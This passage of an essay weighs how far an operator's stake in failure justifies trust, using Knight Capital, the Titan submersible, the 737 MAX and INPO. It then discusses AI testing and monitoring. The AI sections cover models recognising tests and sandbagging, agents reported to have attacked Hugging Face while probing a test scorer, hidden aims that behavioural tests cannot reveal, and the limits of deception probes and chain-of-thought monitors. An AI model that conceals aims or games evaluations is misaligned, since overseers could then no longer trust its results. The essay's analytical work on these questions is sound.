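Knight could also have detected the problem. The SEC gives the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those going in, which would have shown almost immediately that something was wrong. Knight had a strong reason to use such a check and needed no new science to do so. It didn't, probably because nobody was thinking about Power Peg. Any large program contains thousands of places where something might go wrong, and fear of loss makes people careful only about the ones they think of.

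Knight's $12 million fine was less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost. If the risk of losing that much hadn't led the firm to install better controls, the risk of a $12 million fine probably wouldn't have either. The rule behind the fine may have been more useful, because it specified which kinds of controls brokers needed.

### A chief executive on board his own submersible

Unlike Knight's managers, who risked their firm, Stockton Rush risked his life. Rush was the chief executive of OceanGate, which took paying passengers to see the wreck of the *Titanic*. On 18 June 2023 he was piloting its submersible, the *Titan*, when it imploded and killed him and the four other people on board.

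Rush had almost exactly as much to lose as his passengers, which is about as close as an operator can get to sharing their fate. He was taking a bigger risk than Taleb and Sandis asked of helicopter mechanics.

He did not know how long the hull would last. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* explains that deep-diving submersibles usually have hulls of steel or titanium, but the *Titan*'s had a cylinder of carbon fibre. OceanGate never confirmed that the finished cylinder was as strong as its design assumed. It tried to make up for this with two monitoring systems. One measured strain in the hull so that staff could look for problems after each dive, and the other monitored the hull for sounds of damage during a dive. The second system was supposed to warn the pilot early enough to return to the surface, but the company had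 never shown that it would.

The *Titan* had already completed 13 dives to the *Titanic*, according to the BBC. This record was weak evidence of safety, because a submersible with a 10% chance of imploding on every dive would still have a 25% chance of completing 13 in a row. Each dive probably also made the next one more dangerous, because the Canadian investigators concluded that the hull had likely accumulated damage with each dive.

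OceanGate also had evidence of a problem. In 2022, less than a year before the disaster, passengers heard a loud bang on the submersible's 80th dive. Rush said that the *Titan* had shifted in its frame. The BBC reports that sensors later showed the noise was caused by layers of the carbon fibre separating. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) found that OceanGate should have analysed the data from that expedition and acted on it, but took no action.

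Rush lacked some knowledge he could have gained by testing, and he did not use some he already had. Although his presence on board was strong evidence that he believed the *Titan* was safe, it was only weak evidence that he was right. Like one of the operators in the worked example, he overrated his own checks.

Rush had a stake in continuing to dive as well as in surviving. *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, from The Republic (2025), reports that financial pressure led OceanGate to leave the submersible outdoors over a Canadian winter, and that temperature changes weakened its hull. An operator who fears failure can still have a strong motive to believe his system is safe, because any other conclusion would put him out of business.

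Nobody outside the company corrected Rush. The *Titan* hadn't gone through the independent review that is standard for submersibles, no country had registered it, and Canada's transport regulator never inspected it. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable. A passenger would have learned much more from an independent engineer's report on the hull than from seeing Rush board with her.

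### The airliner whose maker helped to certify it

Airline passengers have an independent regulator, but it doesn't always do the safety checks itself. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved flight software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down again and again until the pilots lost control. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the pilots on that flight didn't know it existed and couldn't take precautions against it, even though their lives were at stake.

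Boeing knew much more, but its checks were poor. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A pilot who copes with one fault in a quiet simulator may not cope when several warnings go off at once, so the tests couldn't show whether the assumption was safe.

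US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. This is sensible because Boeing's engineers know more about a new Boeing aircraft than the government does. Greenspan trusted loan officers for the same reason. But delegation works only if the company reports bad news to the FAA.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in 2020, found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about this, but the information didn't reach the FAA.

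Boeing stood to lose a great deal from a crash, and the grounding of the 737 MAX later cost it around $20 billion. But it also stood to lose from a thorough review, because the aircraft's main selling point was that pilots of older 737s could fly it with little extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator sessions, and the FAA might have required those sessions if Boeing had described MCAS as a major new system. Like Desmond's scientists, Boeing therefore had a reason to avoid a test it might not pass.

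In this case, certification itself depended partly on Boeing's stake, so the two weren't separate reasons for confidence. Passengers who believed that the government had inspected the aircraft were partly relying on Boeing's own incentive to be careful.

The premise about withdrawing the machine was also false for a while. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world could have grounded the aircraft at any time, but most did so only after the second crash.

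### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes how the US nuclear industry responded. The title refers to the companies that owned the plants, which feared that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and shut them all down. Each company therefore had much to lose from an accident at a plant it didn't run.

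A company in this position can't protect itself just by running its own plants carefully. It also needs to know whether other companies' plants are safe, and to be able to put pressure on the companies running unsafe ones. By the end of 1979, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do both.

Three Mile Island had shown the utilities how much they could gain by sharing what they knew. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the instruments had misled the operators in much the same way. They brought the reactor under control, but the crew at Three Mile Island was never told what they had learned. Part of INPO's job was to collect reports of such incidents and send them to every plant.

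INPO also inspected the plants, using teams that included experienced staff on loan from other companies. The teams watched operators at work, looked at maintenance and training, and graded each plant. Chief executives learned at a private annual meeting how their plants compared with everyone else's, which could embarrass those at the bottom.

INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that owned it did little in response. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left soon afterwards.

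Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure could be too weak on its own. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator, which could close a plant that ignored its peers. The companies could also cooperate unusually easily. Most sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to gain from one another's troubles and could share information that rival manufacturers might keep secret.

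Fear led the nuclear companies to let outsiders in to look for problems. Those outsiders ran similar reactors, so they could often recognise bad practice. This was the important difference from the *Titan*. Rush had more to lose than any electricity executive, but he relied on his own judgement of his own machine.

It is harder to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much less common in the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the companies made more money when their reactors kept running. Like the disasters, INPO is a hand-picked case, since people write about it because it seems to have worked.

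INPO's inspections didn't catch everything, either. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid in one spot, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, despite visits from INPO and government inspectors. Inspectors from other plants are good at spotting departures from normal practice, but are more likely to miss a danger that the whole industry underestimates.

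## How much can testing and looking inside establish?

The leak at Davis-Besse shows that anyone who relies on a check needs to know what it can detect. People can check an opaque system by running it to see how well it performs, or by studying what happens inside it.

### Relying on a good record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that patients got better. Theories about how treatments work have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it didn't.

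Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend a similar attitude to computer simulations. They base it on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, according to which you are justified in believing something if your belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if you can't explain the process. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, you can expect another tomorrow, but a good cup that came out of a bad machine by luck gives you little reason to expect another.

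Goldman doesn't require people to know that their process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think scientists should give reasons for trusting any method they use to show that a simulation is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by scattering people at random. If the program that produces the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is.

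Mathematical checks on the program and comparisons with measurements are strong evidence, while an expert's opinion is weak evidence on its own. Scientists can also build several models with different structures and see whether they agree. Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other dividing the population into cells on a map. Agreement between such models makes it less likely that a result comes from a quirk of one of them, but this agreement is much weaker evidence if the models share an assumption. Before 2008, for example, banks could have compared many risk models that agreed because they all relied on data from the same two good decades.

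Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the bolder claim that being able to run an AI model at will is necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. A user first states a "contract", which specifies the situations the model will face and what counts as success. She then collects evidence about how the model behaves. If she has plenty of examples from those situations, she can measure how often the model succeeds. Otherwise, she has to infer its success rate from its behaviour in other situations.

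Shen is convincing about the first case. In the second, running the model may not be enough, because the user doesn't know which inputs to try. Shen grants that interpretability can help when data are scarce or the contract is vague. This concession matters because the situations people worry about most are often rare ones that nobody has collected examples of.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks people often accept opacity when they don't need to. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a model with three rules is just as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

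- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- someone with more than three previous offences.

A judge can see at once what simple rules leave out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Simple rules also need fewer entries, so clerks have fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

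Rudin is equally critical of explaining an opaque model by building a second model that imitates it. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. Even when the two agree, the imitation may reach its answer in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since it could get similar results from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data.

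*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers this kind of criticism by saying that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand an opaque system and make more accurate decisions with it. Even if they do, the system may be no safer to use alone. A rough explanation might prompt a doctor to question a strange recommendation, but it wouldn't show how often the recommendations are wrong.

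Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her evidence is good for data made up of meaningful quantities, such as ages and numbers of convictions. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, though she thinks researchers can make even those models partly readable. But nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that can translate a novel or fix a computer program.

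Her argument gives operators a good reason to try a simple model first, but it doesn't help much with systems that have no simple substitute. It also shows a problem with relying on an operator's self-interest, because a company can charge for every COMPAS prediction but would struggle to sell three rules that a judge could memorise.

### How many tests would be enough?

When an opaque system has no readable substitute, people have to rely more heavily on testing it. Suppose it fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

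(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The *Titan* had made 13 successful dives to the *Titanic*, which rule out only failure rates above about 21%.

Three hundred trials might be enough for a program that suggests replies to emails, but aircraft software has to be far more reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that their research began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. To support such a claim by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 34 years for ten thousand computers running day and night. They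 would also have to start again after any change that might affect reliability, such as the update that produced L104.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers two ways around this. The first is to plot how failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, and extrapolate from the trend. Butler and Finelli found that this still required far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write different versions of the same program, so that one version can take over if another fails.

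Separate versions help most if they fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But suppose both teams misunderstood the same instruction, and one in every thousand failures of the first version is also a failure of the second. The versions will then fail together once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often. The engineers would need to run the system for about 100 million hours to see one such failure, so they can't easily test whether the versions are independent.

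Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". For example, Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that the UK regulator admitted it couldn't fully verify the software of the A320 airliner, although regulators had certified the aircraft.

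This doesn't mean the A320 was unsafe. Engineers can read ordinary software as well as test it, and they can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Johnson and Butler argue that this is practical only if designers plan for it from the start, for instance by limiting how many components interact. Like Rudin, they would change the system to make it easier to check. AI developers can do much less of this with a large neural network, because they don't write its rules and have no precise specification of qualities such as honesty.

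AI models are at least quick to test. A developer could run a million trials, and if none failed, that would put the failure rate below about three in a million. But if people used the model a billion times a day, that rate would still allow 3,000 failures daily.

### When use differs from the tests

These calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. *The Checking Problem* (2026) shows how misleading an average can be when they aren't. It compares four AI models on several kinds of work that regulated firms do. Their overall scores ranged only from 0.927 to 0.969. One task, reconciliation, was to check whether a financial statement agrees with other records and find the size of any discrepancy. Three of the models scored at least 0.917 on it, but the fourth scored 0.319. A firm that relied on the overall scores could have chosen the fourth model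 for reconciliation.

People may also fail to notice when they move from a task that a model does well to one it does badly. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026), an anonymous paper about when organisations should use AI, describes an experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI improved the consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't.

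A model can pass a fair test that measures the wrong thing. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated asthmatic patients as lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who received that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent asthmatic patients home, where some might have died. Testing the model on more hospital records wouldn't have revealed this danger, because doctors had already treated the asthmatic patients in those records as high-risk. Someone had to notice that the model linked asthma to lower risk and know why that was a problem.

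The system in use also has to be the one that passed the tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't confirm this from public documents or ordinary access to the models. After the JetBlue incident, airlines could at least look up which of their aircraft were running L104.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models are good at telling tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested, just as a learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

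*The Open-Box Fallacy* reports a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who collected records of models in tests and in real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, meaning that, given one record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

A model can recognise a test and still behave normally. But Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that people can prompt or train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests. Models may also interfere with how a test is marked. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic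 scorer worked.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests can't show that a model has no hidden aims. A model that always conceals such an aim during tests will have the same record as a model without one. This is the bottom row of the worked example, where unsafe machines pass as often as safe ones. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the 3/n bound then applies only to situations that the model recognises as tests.

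Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing is often adequate for other questions. If a model writes a working cyberattack once, testers know that it can. They can also measure whether it treats two groups of people differently. But governments increasingly want evidence that models *don't* have hidden aims or dangerous tendencies. In all seven of the laws and sets of guidelines that Seth and Sankarapu examined closely, checking some of the safety claims required more access to models than independent testers usually get.

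Their argument is strongest for a model that conceals its aims perfectly. Suppose instead that a model misses the signs of a test one time in ten, and misbehaves whenever it does. If these mistakes were independent, it would have about a 0.5% chance of behaving well in all 50 of 50 tests. They probably aren't, because tests written by the same people tend to look artificial in the same ways. Testers would therefore probably gain more from making their tests varied and realistic than from running more of the same ones.

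### What researchers have found inside models

The other response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on how a model answers. The best-known case for this is Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He compares training a model to growing a plant, because developers control the conditions but don't design the structure that results.

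A neural network is made of computing units called neurons, which become more or less active as the network processes an input. Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for something a person could recognise. Some do in networks that classify pictures. One neuron, for example, responds to cars, partly using input from other neurons that detect wheels underneath. But most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated things. These networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading the concepts across overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

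To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature and label it if they can see what the texts have in common. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers may have found only about 3%.

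Researchers can also test whether a feature does what its label suggests. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. More recently, they have traced how features activate one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which leads to "Austin". Such a trace is much better evidence than the model's own account of how it reached the answer, but researchers have traced only a few of these paths by hand and expect there to be millions.

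Other researchers look for a single property, such as deception, without trying to explain the whole model. They collect examples of honest and deceptive answers and find a formula that uses the network's internal activity to tell them apart. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such formulas, called linear probes, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also report several studies in which probes worked better than sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

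Those results are impressive, but with a 1% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false when deception is rare. If a model gave a million answers and only 100 were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The researchers also needed examples of deception to build the probe, so it may miss kinds of deception that weren't in their examples. Testers have the same difficulty with situations they didn't think of.

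*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a more general pattern in how models handle information. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many separate processes can use. If the title's claim is right, reading the workspace could be a useful shortcut to what a model is working on. It would be a safety check only to the extent that harmful plans have to pass through it.

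### Could a scan find a deceptive model?

Amodei wants interpretability to become something like a brain scan that has a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei thinks watching a model's behaviour is a poor way to find deception, a bit like asking somebody whether he is a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you can't rely on it.

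He describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help investigators who know something is wrong. Someone inspecting a new model has a harder job, because she has to decide when to stop looking if she finds nothing.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to share Amodei's hope for highly reliable methods. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that people who make the case for relying on interpretability apply a double standard. They are right that a clever model could fool any test of its behaviour, but they don't look as hard for weaknesses in interpretability. The tools make errors, and superposition makes it easy to miss things. To rule out deception, researchers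 would have to show that nothing deceptive remains in the parts they haven't understood. Even understanding 99% of a model might not be enough, and they are nowhere near that.

Nanda later corrected his account of Amodei's claim, noting that Amodei hadn't explicitly said interpretability was the *only* reliable way to detect deception. Both want more interpretability research, but they disagree about how reliable it can become. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for AI much more intelligent than people. He isn't very confident about this, partly because AI systems may make discoveries in the field. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summed up his view by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

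He recommends combining several imperfect methods. If each method misses 30% of deceptive models and their errors are independent, three methods together miss only 2.7%, and six miss less than 0.1%. But if 5% of deceptive models can fool every method, adding more methods will never reduce the share missed below 5%. Interpretability is valuable even if it is no more accurate than testing, because it probably fails for different reasons.

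For now, Nanda's position looks stronger. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu, who think interpretability is necessary for detecting hidden aims, still judged that it wasn't mature enough to detect them on its own. But Amodei's bet runs until at least 2030, so it is too early to say he has lost it.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Nanda thinks that monitoring this text is probably an easier way to catch problems in the near future than interpretability. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for his view. OpenAI had a monitor that read its models' reasoning, but hadn't used it on the tests involved. The company later concluded that the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI was judging its own monitor, but the agents had discussed what they were doing in plain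 words.

Written reasoning can also leave things out. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models often used hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Nanda agrees that the text may not show how a model reached its answer, but thinks models probably need to write out their reasoning for tasks at the limit of their ability, much as people need paper for long division. If he is right, monitoring should work best on difficult plans and worst on tasks a model can do without writing anything down.

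More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model, was harder to monitor. A developer can't assume that a monitor that caught problems in one model will work as well on the next.

### Knowing how a model works and deciding to use it

Even if researchers could explain a model completely, somebody would still have to decide what to use it for. *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that knowing how a model works doesn't settle this question. It cites a 2026 study of a model in a clinical setting, in which Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect hazards from the model's internal activity and how well the model dealt with them in its answers. The model often contained information about the danger but still didn't produce the right output.

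The paper compares using an AI model to licensing a surgeon, who has to pass examinations and complete supervised practice, and can lose her licence if her results are poor. It proposes that a model should have to meet six conditions for each particular use:

- Most of its actual use falls within the approved purpose.
- Someone can check its outputs.
- Someone monitors it for failures after release.
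- A named person or organisation is responsible for it.
- People it affects can appeal against its decisions.
- There are rules for when to withdraw it.

A model that fails any one condition shouldn't go into use, however well it does on the others, because a good appeals process can't make up for a lack of monitoring. Monitoring often seems to be missing in practice. A review that the paper cites found that only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US regulator included a plan to study how the device performed after release.

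The six conditions are less helpful against hidden aims. Hill's objection to comparing people with machines applies here, because medical boards already know a lot about how people behave. Monitoring and withdrawal also depend on seeing failures early enough to limit the damage, so they protect better against a program that often misreads X-rays than against one that behaves well for years and then causes a disaster. For the second kind of program, evidence from inside the model may be very useful, though it can't settle every question about the program's use.

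It is also easy to satisfy such conditions on paper. Knight Capital's system reported its own error, but staff generally didn't read its emails.

### Trusting the tools

Anyone who checks a system relies on tools that may also be faulty. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, using the example of a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into instructions a computer can run.

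Thompson changed a compiler so that it secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made the compiler insert both this change and the new one whenever it compiled its own source code. He could then delete both changes from the source code. People could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong, but each new compiler would still insert the back door. Some of Thompson's colleagues copied his compiler and never found the back door, although they noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself.

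In 2009, David Wheeler showed how to detect this kind of attack. You compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If the final result is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect does what its source code says. The second compiler may have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain a trick that compiling this source code would trigger.

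Wheeler's method doesn't tell you whether to trust whoever wrote the source code. In 2024, programmers discovered a back door in xz, a widely used program for compressing files. One of xz's maintainers had put part of the back door into the official release after more than two years of useful contributions.

AI researchers have an even harder problem. They can't repeat Wheeler's comparison by training a model again, because a different random starting point can produce a different model. Their tools may also be opaque. A model with 30 million features has too many for people to label by hand, so Anthropic's researchers use another AI model to help label them. If that model makes mistakes, the researchers may misunderstand what they find. They can check a sample by hand or compare the labels with an unrelated model's, but they can't check every label this way.

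Durán and Formanek meet the same difficulty when they ask scientists to justify the methods used to justify a simulation. They admit they can't say where this chain of reliable methods ends. In practice, it ends when people decide they have checked enough and rely on someone else for the rest. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting the claim that it contains no hidden tricks. For an AI model, those people include whoever trained it, whoever built the tools for inspecting it and whoever reports the results.

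## Do AI developers' own interests justify trust in their models?

Most of the people who train an AI model, inspect it and report the results work for the company that sells it. Outsiders who rely on the model are in much the same position as airline passengers. They can't examine the model, but they can ask whether its developer would suffer enough from a failure to have made sure it is safe.

### The case for trusting developers

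Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give three reasons why even a company that cared only about profit would try to build safe AI. Customers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, and a bad failure damages the company's reputation. People the product harms can sue. Accidents can also lead governments to impose burdensome rules on the whole industry.

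The three worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, and they don't believe AI companies care only about profit. They point out that employees care about how their products affect people, and they expect these motives to push almost entirely towards safety. So they treat a purely profit-driven company as a kind of worst case.

Lawsuits have become a much more serious threat since then. In November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over cyberattacks by its models, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Eight other states had sued a month earlier, alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. More than 30 private lawsuits concern a mass shooting in British Columbia.

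An AI developer can't count on its economic value to protect it from lawsuits. California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public, even though the state had a financial reason not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the AI industry had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

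Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks companies can also be made to compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

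The need to attract engineers may be a better incentive than the fear of losing customers, because it doesn't depend on an accident happening first. Engineers also know more than most customers about what careful work looks like. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and his company benefits if people believe it. Even he says the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real".

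Zvi Mowshowitz is more doubtful in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what attracts recruits. His bigger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to have the most influence, and this encourages everyone else to go faster. He also thinks the best current safety practices are far from good enough, so every company could copy them and still build dangerous systems.

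In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. The bet succeeds only if Anthropic's influence on safety does more good than its effect on the speed of AI development does harm, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure either.

### Where the incentives fall short

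Askell and colleagues conclude that AI companies have the same kinds of incentives as other companies, but weaker ones. Customers can't judge how safe an AI system is, just as they can't evaluate aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad plan if the first failure might be catastrophic.

Many of the people at risk aren't customers. When a court buys a biased program for predicting crime, the bias hurts defendants, not the court. Even well-informed customers have little reason to pay for safety that mostly protects other people.

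Like Shavell's electricity company, a developer may cause more harm than it or its insurer can cover, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to such disasters. Even a very rich developer may be unable to cover the damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei has warned that misaligned AI agents (those pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) could soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November was the largest in history and raised $81.3 billion. The company could try to raise more after a disaster, but investors would probably be reluctant.

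Government regulation could make up for some of this. Askell and colleagues think it will be hard to get right, because regulators need to understand the technology in detail and companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, market pressure and liability might do very little to restrain developers. A company with a huge technical advantage wouldn't need to please its customers, and nobody could enforce a court judgment after a big enough catastrophe.

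All these problems would exist even if there were only one AI company. Competition adds another, because careful work takes time and the first company to release a new kind of system may win most of the market. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two equally skilled developers are racing, and finishing first is worth 100 while finishing second is worth nothing. If they take equal care, each has an even chance of winning. If one hurries while the other is careful, the one that hurries wins 80% of the time. The winner's system then causes an accident with a probability of 5% if it was careful and 25% if it hurried. The best choice depends on how much an accident would cost the developer:

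| Developer's loss from an accident | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Hurry (60 against 47.5) | Hurry (37.5 against 19) |
| 200 | Be careful (45 against 40) | Hurry (25 against 18) |
| 300 | Be careful (42.5 against 20) | Be careful (17 against 12.5) |

The numbers in brackets are average payoffs. For example, if a developer with 100 to lose hurries while its rival is careful, it gets 0.8 × (100 − 0.25 × 100) = 60.

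If each developer has 100 to lose, both hurry and get 37.5 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both were careful. With 200 to lose, a developer is careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too. With 300 to lose, both are careful whatever the other does. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect any of these choices unless somebody makes the developer pay for it.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They also admit that being first may not be worth much in AI because later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which would give developers less reason to hurry.

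"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that help companies cooperate: they trust each other, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, they all lose a lot if nobody is, a company loses little by being careful alone, and a company gains little by cheating. Courts and regulators can change some of these conditions by making accidents more expensive, but a company also needs a way to find out what its rivals are doing.

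### Can journalists keep developers honest?

If customers can't tell which systems are safe, perhaps journalists and other commentators can find out for them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) models this as a game between a developer, a user, a commentator and a regulator. The developer can build a safe system or save money by building an unsafe one. The commentator can either guess or pay to investigate, and advice based on an investigation is always right. The user either follows the advice or never adopts the system. The regulator can pay to enforce the rules, and then punishes any unsafe developer it catches.

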